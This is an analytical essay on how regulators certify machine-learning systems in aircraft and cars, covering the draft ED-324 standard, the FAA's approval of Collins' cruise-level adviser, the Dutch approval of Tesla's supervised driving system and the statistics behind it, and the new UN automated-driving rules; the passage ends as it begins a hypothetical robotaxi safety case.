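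Aircraft makers can follow DO-178C for both EASA and the FAA because an international committee wrote it and both regulators accept it. ED-324/ARP6983 is supposed to play the same role for machine learning. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and the US-based SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and both regulators take part.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first edition covers only models that are frozen before use and trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. It stops at assurance level C, so developers can't use it if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

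An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and says the group will next meet on 7 December. Worked examples, supporting information and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due by 30 June 2027.

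The delay is a practical problem for EASA, which wants to use the standard in its rulemaking under the AI Act. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice. The committee told the FAA meeting that its approach was "performance-based", with requirements for performance and data quality set at system level. But the FAA's objection is about emphasis, because a standard can require a performance test while most of its objectives still concern plans, reviews and records.

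### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace gave the FAA a concrete case in its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The best altitude depends on the airliner's weight, the wind and the air temperature, and usually rises as the aircraft burns fuel. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommendation but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead.

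Collins engineer Kyle Ford told a panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that Collins wanted to test the certification path (Evans 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins trained the network in advance and froze it.

The function is classed as level D because it only gives advice. The pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion, and following one will most likely waste fuel. Level D also avoids the parts of DO-178C that are hardest for a neural network to meet, since the standard requires structural coverage only from level C upwards. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, had already argued that a low-criticality learned system could meet every objective of the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how developers build it. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends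 their workflow to level C for a network that reads airport signs.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain. The paper also explained how Collins had collected and prepared the training data, and which tools and settings it had used for training. It then reported test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements. Much of this evidence would also belong in a European learning assurance file.

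After more than a year, the two sides agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, a type of document that settles a certification question existing guidance does not answer. The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment, so Collins can use the same method under each. The network was a small part of a larger system, but the FAA did not relax any requirements for that reason.

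The issue paper settles a method of compliance but does not by itself approve equipment for installation. It is also a narrow precedent, because Collins had a conventional algorithm that could calculate the right answer for any input, just as the ACAS Xu researchers had a lookup table, whereas the developer of a runway detector has only labelled images. The FAA has since continued with individual projects and research, including a study of a hypothetical level A system.

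### What the FAA wants to measure

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples in the last column are hypothetical and do not come from Collins.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a cruise-level network |
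|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the data | Within 1,000 feet of the algorithm's answer in 99% of test cases |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Never suggests an altitude above the aircraft's limit, even with invalid inputs |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Suggestions cost on average less than 0.5% extra fuel |
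| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The fuel figure holds with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | 100 kg more weight shifts the suggestion by at most one flight level |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Test cases in every band of weight, wind and temperature |

Five of the FAA's six characteristics describe the finished model, but measuring them requires good data. Precision compares the model's outputs with the expected answers in the dataset, so a correct output counts as an error if its label is wrong. The expected error is meaningful only if the test cases resemble real flights. The sixth characteristic overlaps with EASA's data objectives, but it concerns whether the data cover every valid input, not whether each condition appears as often as it does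 in service.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, is the final report of an FAA research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It reviews existing verification methods, as well as run-time monitors and plans for what the aircraft should do when a learned component fails. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, favours keeping existing methods wherever they are adequate.

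### Should a regulator judge the process or the model?

One argument for the FAA's approach is that passengers depend on the finished model. Ford argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". A careful process can still produce a bad network, and two teams following the same process will produce different networks. Learning assurance also lacks DO-178C's long service record. If EASA and the committee fix the rules before anyone has much experience, they may require work that adds little safety. Starting with a level D adviser lets the regulator learn from mistakes that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

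EASA's strongest argument is that nobody can judge a test result without knowing how the test data were made. In the runway example, an assessor who saw only "50 misses in 10,000 images" would not know that the images came from 100 landings, or that only 200 of the images were hazy. Investigators also need the development record after an incident, to find out whether the cause was a mislabelled image, a gap in the data or a conversion error. If each applicant negotiates privately with the regulator, other companies learn little from the result.

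In practice, the two regulators ask for much of the same evidence. EASA requires performance tests on independent data and does not insist on qualified training software. The FAA asked Collins how it had collected its data and trained its network. The remaining difference would matter most for a developer with excellent test results but poor records, such as one who bought a trained model from another company. The FAA's approach leaves more room to accept such a model if the developer can build a trustworthy test set.

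Neither approach works well when failures must be extremely rare. US guidance limits failures with major effects, which usually lead to level C, to about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 failure-free hours would support that figure, which is demanding but conceivable in simulation. For hazardous failures, usually level B, the limit is one in 10 million hours, and the same rule requires 30 million failure-free hours. Above level C, a developer would therefore have to rely mostly on confidence in the process, and nobody has yet shown how much confidence the process justifies for learned systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

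Bezzecchi and colleagues want the regulators to converge on the joint standard, which each would endorse in its own guidance. Until then, they propose that EASA and the FAA use their existing safety agreement to accept each other's findings, run joint pilot projects, and publish more detailed issue papers for common uses. They advise manufacturers to build modular learned components that can meet the stricter of the two sets of requirements. They warn that having to certify everything twice could make some safety improvements too expensive. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, also wants mutual recognition and warns that regulators who move too quickly on their own could create rules that are impossible to harmonise later.

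A joint pilot project would probably reveal more than comparing documents further. If both regulators assessed the same runway neural network from the same file, they would have to state which missing record or test result would make them refuse it. A cruise-level adviser poses too little risk to force that decision.

### A network that would fly the aircraft

A network with direct control of an airliner's elevators or rudder could cause a catastrophe, so it would normally need level A. Neither regulator has an agreed general route for certifying a network at that level. The first edition of the joint standard stops at level C, and EASA will initially accept only learned components that contain no level A or B items. EASA also does not allow a lower level merely because the network is part of a larger system. A developer who wants to rely on a run-time monitor would have to justify it in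 the safety assessment.

The restriction to supervised learning also excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a network to imitate a pilot or an existing algorithm, but many learned controllers practise in a simulator and receive a numerical reward for good results. They have no fixed set of examples with correct answers, so an auditor can't check labels and would have to examine the reward and the simulator instead. If the simulator leaves out icing, for example, the controller never learns to handle it.

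The statistics of testing also change when a network steers the aircraft. Each steering command affects what the network sees next, whereas a runway detector's output does not if the pilot ignores it. A small steering error can therefore push the aircraft into conditions the training data barely covered, where the network can make larger errors. Testers can still apply Hoeffding's inequality if they count whole simulated flights instead of single commands. With 10,000 flights and no failures, an exact binomial calculation supports a failure rate no higher than about one in 3,300 flights, which is still far above what level A allows.

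*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explores what a level A argument might look like. The FAA-sponsored study, carried out mainly at GE, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A conventional flight management system and autopilot then steer the aircraft.

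The safety argument is organised around three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software standards. Intent means the specified behaviour is what the users and the aircraft need. Correctness means the system does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything the system does beyond its specification is harmless. MCAS on the 737 MAX would have failed on intent, because its code followed a dangerous specification.

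Innocuity is especially difficult to show for a neural network. Cofer (2023) asked how anyone could show that training had introduced no unintended behaviour, and testing can't show this for inputs outside the test set. Paul and colleagues addressed part of the problem outside the network by adding a requirement for the flight management system that receives its output. They assumed level A for research purposes, and their report is not FAA policy.

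Companies that want to certify aircraft soon are keeping neural networks away from the controls. Jean-Guillaume Durand, who co-wrote the proposal to certify networks on measured performance, told the panel Evans reported on that Joby Aviation's autonomous flight system uses machine learning only for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. The rest of the system uses conventional methods, so Joby can apply established software standards to the parts that decide and steer. But if a network gets the position wrong or misses an obstacle, those parts will act on the error unless another sensor or a monitor catches it.

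## Tesla's driver assistance in the Netherlands: approval on driving evidence

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised on 10 April 2026. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Its neural network now steers, brakes and accelerates cars on Dutch roads while a driver supervises. The public case for the system rests mainly on driving records: collision rates, test miles and the number of times a safety driver had to take over.

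The system uses eight cameras and a neural network that Tesla trained to imitate good human drivers. It changes lanes, takes exits, stops at traffic lights and drives through roundabouts. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road, and they remain legally responsible. Sensors in the cabin check that drivers' eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel.

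### Why Tesla needed an exemption

Driver assistance in the EU must normally comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that control steering and speed while the driver supervises. The regulation specifies which manoeuvres a system may start by itself, when it must ask the driver to hold the wheel, and how hard it may corner. *Article 39*, Tesla's published evidence dossier, calls the company's network "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

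That overstates the problem, because a limit on speed or cornering applies to the car's behaviour, and engineers can enforce it on a network's commands with a few lines of ordinary code. Tesla's more convincing complaint is that the regulation forbids manoeuvres the network can perform safely.

Under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer whose new technology conflicts with an existing rule can ask a national authority for approval if it shows that the technology is at least as safe. The approval is provisional and applies only in that country, although other member states may accept it. The European Commission can extend it to the whole EU only if the member states support this in a vote. According to RDW, Ford used Article 39 for its hands-free motorway driving.

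Tesla requested five exemptions and offered specific evidence for each:

| The system may | Some of Tesla's evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Start manoeuvres by itself on motorways without asking for hands on the wheel, if it can see the driver | 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, against 528 in 106 million by hand |
| 2. Do the same on other roads | 34 minor collisions in 214 million lane changes, against 1,158 in 394 million by hand |
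| 3. Start a manoeuvre even if the driver seems inattentive or has just received a warning | A warning came in the 7 seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes |
| 4. Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55–75% fewer events of 3 m/s² or more than in manual driving |
| 5. Exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic | Faster than the median of surrounding traffic in 12 of 680 samples |

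Some of this evidence doesn't address the exemption it is meant to support. For the third request, a regulator needs to know what happens when the car changes lanes while the driver is distracted. Tesla shows that the driver was distracted in only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, but that is still about 13 million. For the fifth, Tesla shows that the car usually speeds no more than the vehicles around it, which does not show that speeding with them is safe.

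The lane-change figures imply 99% fewer minor collisions on motorways, while Tesla reports 52% fewer for motorway driving as a whole. Part of the gap may come from drivers taking over before the most difficult lane changes, which puts those lane changes in the manual group.

### Collision rates by road type

Tesla's main evidence compares collision rates in North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. With the system on, Tesla's newest cars had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million highway miles, or 0.118 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had 2,430 in 11,409 million miles, or 0.213 per million miles. The rate with the system on was 45% lower, a rate ratio of 0.55.

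The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.46 to 0.66, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Tesla also compared the American results for the system with manually driven Teslas in Europe:

| Road type | System, North America | Manual, North America | Ratio | Manual, Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 0.117 | 1.00 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.252 | 0.57 |
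| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.454 | 0.84 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.96 |

*Major collisions per million miles, January to October 2025*

Most of the advantage disappears when the system is compared with European drivers. The differences on highways and local roads are well within what chance could produce. Over the same distance and mix of roads, European drivers would have had about 435 major collisions. The system had 382, or 12% fewer.

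This comparison may be unfair to the system. Manually driven Teslas crash far more often in North America than in Europe, so North American roads are probably more dangerous. A European regulator would want collision rates for the system and for human drivers on the same European roads. Tesla could not supply them because only its engineers had used the system in Europe before the approval, and they had driven too little.

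### What the rate ratio leaves out

A rate ratio measures the effect of the system only if the two groups drove in similar conditions. The system drove 63% of its miles on highways, where collisions are rarest, compared with 46% for manual drivers. The ratio for all North American driving would have been 0.39 if Tesla had ignored road type, and 0.51 if manual drivers had used the same mix of roads as the system.

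Tesla acknowledges that it could not make the same correction for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. It describes its results as "observational associations", not estimates of cause and effect.

These gaps could account for the whole difference. Suppose the system has no effect on safety, and Teslas have one major collision per 10 million miles in easy conditions and four in difficult ones, such as rain at night. Manual drivers do 30% of their miles in difficult conditions, so they average 1.9 collisions per 10 million miles. Drivers who use the system switch it off when the weather turns bad, so only 5% of its miles are difficult. Its average is therefore 1.15, which is 0.61 times the manual average.

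Nobody outside Tesla knows how realistic this is, but drivers have a reason to behave this way, because the user manual warns that poor visibility "can significantly degrade performance". The people who choose to use the system may also differ from other Tesla drivers. Tesla restricted the system's group to cars with its newest computer, Hardware 4, but defined the manual-driving group only by the cars' safety features, so that group can include older cars.

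Tesla counts a collision against the system if it was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver took over at the last moment.

The figures also combine several versions of the software. Tesla released a major update at the end of 2024 and says later updates lowered the collision rate. The European version differs from all of these, so the figures may not apply to it.

### Test miles and test routes in Europe

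Tesla's engineers tested the system in eight European countries: Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Finland. Tesla gives the distance as 793,000 miles in its summary but 994,000 in its mileage breakdown. It reports no major or minor collisions caused by the system.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at the collision rates for manually driven Teslas in Europe, ordinary drivers would have averaged about one collision over the longer distance, with a roughly one-in-three chance of having none. Tesla's trained drivers also manually drove 1.95 million miles in Europe to collect training data, again without a collision.

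The test routes are more informative. Tesla chose one in or around each of six cities (Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome), with many difficult junctions, crossings and lanes. Tesla says it did not train the network on these routes. Its drivers completed them 611 times between June and November 2025. Each encounter with a listed road element counted as one test, and the car failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep it safe or legal.

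| Road element | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 99.2% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 98.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 92.9% |
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 92.9% |
| Tram with right of way | 1,181 | 100% |
| Highway exit | 861 | 94.1% |

Over all 24 kinds of element, the car passed 99% of about 233,000 tests. Each of the 611 drives contained about 380 tests, so the car failed an average of 3.7 tests per drive. The drives covered about 22,900 kilometres in total, or one failure every 10 kilometres. There may have been somewhat fewer interventions than failures if one intervention could count against two elements, such as an intersection and its traffic light. These routes are also much harder than normal driving.

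Tesla calculates a confidence interval for each pass rate as if the tests were independent, but its drivers repeated the Barcelona route 184 times and met the same junctions each time. As with the runway images that came from only 100 landings, the intervals are therefore too narrow to describe performance on new roads.

### A car and its supervisor

Tesla reports no safety-critical events in the route tests. The network and a trained driver achieved that result together, since the driver intervened in about 2,270 of the tests. The American collision rates also depend on human drivers, because they leave out crashes that attentive owners prevented. They are weak evidence of how the network would drive alone.

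Tesla argues that its system should not be judged only by how well it performs manoeuvres, because its safety also depends on driver monitoring, warnings and driver education. This is reasonable for a driver assistance system, but the evidence must then show that ordinary owners supervise it as well as the people in the tests did.

Improving the network can make the network and driver less safe together if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose a network needs correcting 100 times in 1,000 kilometres and the driver misses one error in 10,000, so that one error goes uncorrected every 100,000 kilometres. An improved network needs correcting only 10 times in 1,000 kilometres, but the less attentive driver misses one error in 500. An error now goes uncorrected every 50,000 kilometres, twice as often as before.

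Tesla studied driver attention in its European engineering vehicles. Drivers supervising the system made at least one relevant check before about 92% of lane changes. When driving by hand, they did so before 91% of changes to the left and 81% of changes to the right. But a glance at the car's screen counted as a relevant check, and these were trained test drivers. Tesla says that demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results, but such drives can't establish how attentive an owner will be after six months.

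### What RDW did itself

RDW used Tesla's numbers but also tested the system itself. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed questions in the Dutch parliament in June 2026, describes more than 18 months of work. Its staff carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that the system had driven in Europe.

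RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data and whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate. RDW's data experts independently reviewed the statistical analysis. According to Tesla, the audit of the collision data took several months and covered whether the system had been on in each crash and whether any crash appeared twice. Such an audit can find miscounted crashes but can't supply the weather and traffic data that Tesla lacked.

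The test runs are valuable because RDW chose them and used its own equipment, but they can't establish a low failure rate. Even if the car passed all 1,000, the 3/*n* rule would only bound the failure rate at about one in 330 runs. The runs are mainly useful for checking particular functions, such as whether the car warns a driver who looks away.

RDW's conclusion is also narrower than Tesla's because it compares the system with other driver assistance, not with manual driving as Tesla does. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In June, RDW said "at least as safe", which is enough for Article 39 because the article requires equivalent safety. This does not imply that the system is safer than manual driving, since research from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded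 by insurers, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

The approval came with closer supervision than usual. Tesla must report to RDW every month instead of every year, and RDW can investigate further or impose measures.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

RDW said that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". In late November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that RDW had still not had to intervene over a relevant incident.

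If "relevant" means fatal, the June record is almost uninformative. With no deaths in 24 million kilometres, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 125 deaths per billion kilometres. The Netherlands has nearly 700 road deaths a year, and its motor vehicles cover roughly 140 billion kilometres, so the normal rate is about 5 per billion, roughly a twenty-fifth of that limit. Average drivers would have had an 89% chance of covering the same distance without a death. To show that the system is no worse than average, the cars would need to cover about 600 million kilometres without a death, which would take more than four years at the pace of the first two months.

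If "relevant" includes every crash that sets off an airbag, the same record is impressive. The rate for manually driven Teslas in Europe implies about four such crashes, with a chance of under 2% that none would occur. The value of the record therefore depends on the meaning of "relevant", which RDW's statement does not define.

### The dispute over the data

*Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, by Kirkham and Mannes of Reuters, draws on Tesla's correspondence with regulators, which they obtained through public records requests. Tesla sent RDW a link to its American safety report in November 2024. Shortly after the Dutch approval, it sent Swedish regulators slides in which it claimed that cars using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives.

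Kirkham and Mannes found that Tesla had compared its rate of airbag crashes with an American rate that includes much milder crashes. It had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features. The figure of 32,000 lives assumed that Teslas using the system would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

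Tesla's dossier avoids the worst of these errors by comparing airbag crashes only with other airbag crashes, in Teslas with similar safety features and on the same types of road. In this comparison, the sevenfold advantage shrinks to about twofold over American drivers and almost nothing over European ones. Matta's *Tesla FSD* reports that Elon Musk still repeated the sevenfold claim at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, without offering evidence.

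RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and had audited the data Tesla collected during testing, but it did not say what those data measured. According to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), RDW also denied that Tesla had misled it, as the Dutch infrastructure minister had done. The Swedish investigator Anders Eriksson said that his agency looks beyond headline figures too. RDW's answer is credible because its tests did not depend on the slides, but outsiders have to trust its account of the results.

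The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects mainly to this secrecy. In a letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC asked for evidence that the system adds safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It also asked how hands-off driving affects reaction times, whether RDW had tested at night, and how RDW had assessed drivers who become overconfident after weeks or months. In June, ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* repeated that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that the system makes a positive contribution to road safety.

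RDW replies that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, which limits what it may publish. Tesla had asked the Dutch to promise that its data would never become public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). Trade secrets may justify withholding details of the network, but they seem a weaker reason to withhold RDW's list of test scenarios and how many of them the car failed. An ETSC spokesperson suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for independent checking.

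The letter to the Commission also cited two investigations by the American regulator NHTSA. One concerns whether the system detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras and warns the driver. The other concerns traffic violations, including running red lights. In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported on two fatal American crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons from its reports.

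RDW responds that the American and European versions use different software and are not directly comparable. That may be a good reason not to assume the European version has the same faults. But it equally weakens the favourable American evidence, and Tesla's only large collision study comes from North America. The European route tests also give some reason to take the red-light investigation seriously. Safety drivers intervened at about one traffic light in 40, although the figures don't separate cars about to run a red light from cars that hesitated at a green.

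### Speeding, ice and the EU vote

Officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway questioned how the system handles speed limits and icy roads, and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" misleads drivers. Tesla's route tests could not show how the system handles ice, because Tesla ran them between June and November and no further north than Copenhagen. RDW did test the system in extreme weather but has not published results by condition.

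The driver could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which meant 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. On 3 November, at Tesla's request, RDW approved a cut to 10%, or 55 km/h in the same zone (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts (IT之家, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*), and RDW decided that the change did not require an amended approval. Two weeks later, RDW approved further limits, including a requirement to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

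These changes are explicit rules placed around a learned controller. An inspector can check the 10% cap directly and trace it to a setting, without collision statistics. The changes also remove part of what Tesla had asked for, which was to stop asking drivers on motorways to put their hands on the wheel altogether.

The changes also helped Tesla politically, because Germany had made its support conditional on the new name and the 10% cap. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, counts twelve countries that have approved the system nationally, with 28.7% of the population. If all twelve vote in favour, Germany would bring the total to about 47%, so Tesla would still need several other large countries.

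The responsible committee has discussed the system at two meetings without voting. Its draft agenda for 15 December lists a "possible vote" for the first time. The Netherlands submitted a list of adjustments on 10 November, but the Commission said in a letter of 27 November that the system still needed changes to resolve safety concerns. Matta reports that the changes the Commission wants are not publicly known. The committee could postpone the decision into 2027.

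If the Commission authorises the exemption, Article 40 of the same regulation requires it to start adapting the rules. ETSC expects it to do this by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. Hands-off driving in cities, with the car choosing its own manoeuvres, could then become an ordinary option for every manufacturer. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the national approvals expire after six months if the exemption proposal fails.

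## The UN regulation on automated driving: an audited safety case

Tesla needed an exemption for its supervised system because the existing rules prescribe which manoeuvres a car may make. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in Geneva that writes international vehicle rules, adopted requirements for automated driving systems, which drive without supervision. These requirements contain few fixed tests. Instead, the manufacturer has to argue in a safety case that its system is safe enough, and an authority examines both the argument and the manufacturer.

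### One set of rules under two treaties

The forum voted twice because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU members. Under this agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. Global Technical Regulation 26 has the same technical content but isn't directly binding. It belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each country starts its own rule-making and notifies the forum if it decides it can't adopt the text. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley considers US adoption very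 unlikely. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the new text mostly isn't.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. Enough objections to block it are unlikely, since the June vote was unanimous.

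The rules start at Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At higher levels, nobody has to take over. The regulation covers cars, vans, buses, trucks and some very light vehicles. It does not cover systems that a driver supervises, such as Tesla's. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still work for vehicles without ordinary driver controls.

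### The older method: fixed scenarios and a model driver

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is a good example of the older method. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h and now up to 130. Much of it specifies what the system must do in particular situations, such as when a slower car cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed *v*, is greater than

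*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The tester measures the gap when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The other car must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point. Multiplying the formula by *v* gives *v*²/(2 × 6) + 0.35*v*. This is the braking formula from the first section with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.35 seconds and no margin.

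Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other at 64 km/h, so that *v* is 10 metres per second. The limit is then 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The system fails if the cars collide after starting with a gap of 13 metres, but a collision from 11 metres does not count as a failure of this criterion. Even then, the system must not switch itself off, as under Regulation 152.

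An annex adds two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver to help authorities decide which collisions a person could have prevented. In one model, the driver notices the other car once it strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach the full deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared. In the example, if this driver notices the movement 0.72 seconds before the measuring point, they need a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision. At 13 metres, the system therefore has to avoid a crash that the modelled driver would have had.

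Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers in 38 American near-crashes. They reconstructed each event, removed the driver's braking and let each model brake instead. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed in three events. The second generally braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements. The sample is somewhat unfair to the first model because it includes only drivers who avoided a crash, but the regulation's two models of the same careful driver still behave very differently.

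Fixed criteria are useful because anyone with a test track can check them. They work reasonably well on motorways, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and barriers separate oncoming traffic, but nobody can write a similar set for a city. Regulation 157 already required an assessment of the manufacturer's safety approach to cover situations outside the tests, and Regulation 185 makes such an assessment the main evidence.

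### What the manufacturer and the authority now have to do

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The January draft that Sidley reviewed contains general requirements, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical thresholds.

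The assessment covers the company's safety management system as well as the car. This system is the set of procedures the company uses to find hazards, decide who may accept a risk, control changes and learn from incidents. It has to cover the product's whole life, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company. An auditor might pick one near miss from the test drives and find out who investigated it, whether anyone updated the hazard analysis, and whether a manager trying to meet a launch date could overrule the engineers. Such an audit can show that the company is able to find its own mistakes, but it can't show that the car will brake when it needs to.

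The manufacturer then submits the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. Some companies already write safety cases voluntarily, and Waymo has had outsiders audit its own.

Much of the evidence will come from simulation, so the manufacturer also has to show that its simulator is credible. The usual way is to run the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator. Suppose that in 50 such pairs, the simulated car stopped up to 0.8 metres shorter than the real one. A simulated stop 2 metres before a pedestrian then supports the safety case, but one at 0.5 metres does not. Camera networks are harder to simulate, because a network may recognise a computer-generated pedestrian more easily than a real one in drizzle. The comparison also covers only conditions reproduced on the track. Regulators are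 still working out the details. Participants at a recent workshop on simulated tests for other vehicle rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, left open how to define levels of credibility and how large the safety margins should be.

Engineers can stage dangerous situations with dummies on a test track, and road tests add situations that nobody planned. The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests. Even ten runs can reveal a false claim. If the manufacturer reported one failure per 1,000 runs of a scenario and that rate were accurate, the authority would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of seeing two or more failures in ten runs.

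After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authority and revise its hazard analysis. Each car must store data for this purpose. Monitoring can reveal failures too rare to appear in tests, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

Most of these steps depend on the judgement of officials, and every country that applies the regulation must accept the judgement of the authority that grants the approval. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) record that Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that receive approvals from abroad. The British representative answered that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A manufacturer could therefore look for the most lenient authority, and other countries would have to admit its cars based on a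 safety case that their own officials may be unable to assess.

### A small safety case for yielding at a crossing

A hypothetical robotaxi drives in a city at up to 50 km/h, in any weather except snow. Its maker claims that it yields to pedestrians at marked crossings at least as reliably as a competent and careful driver.

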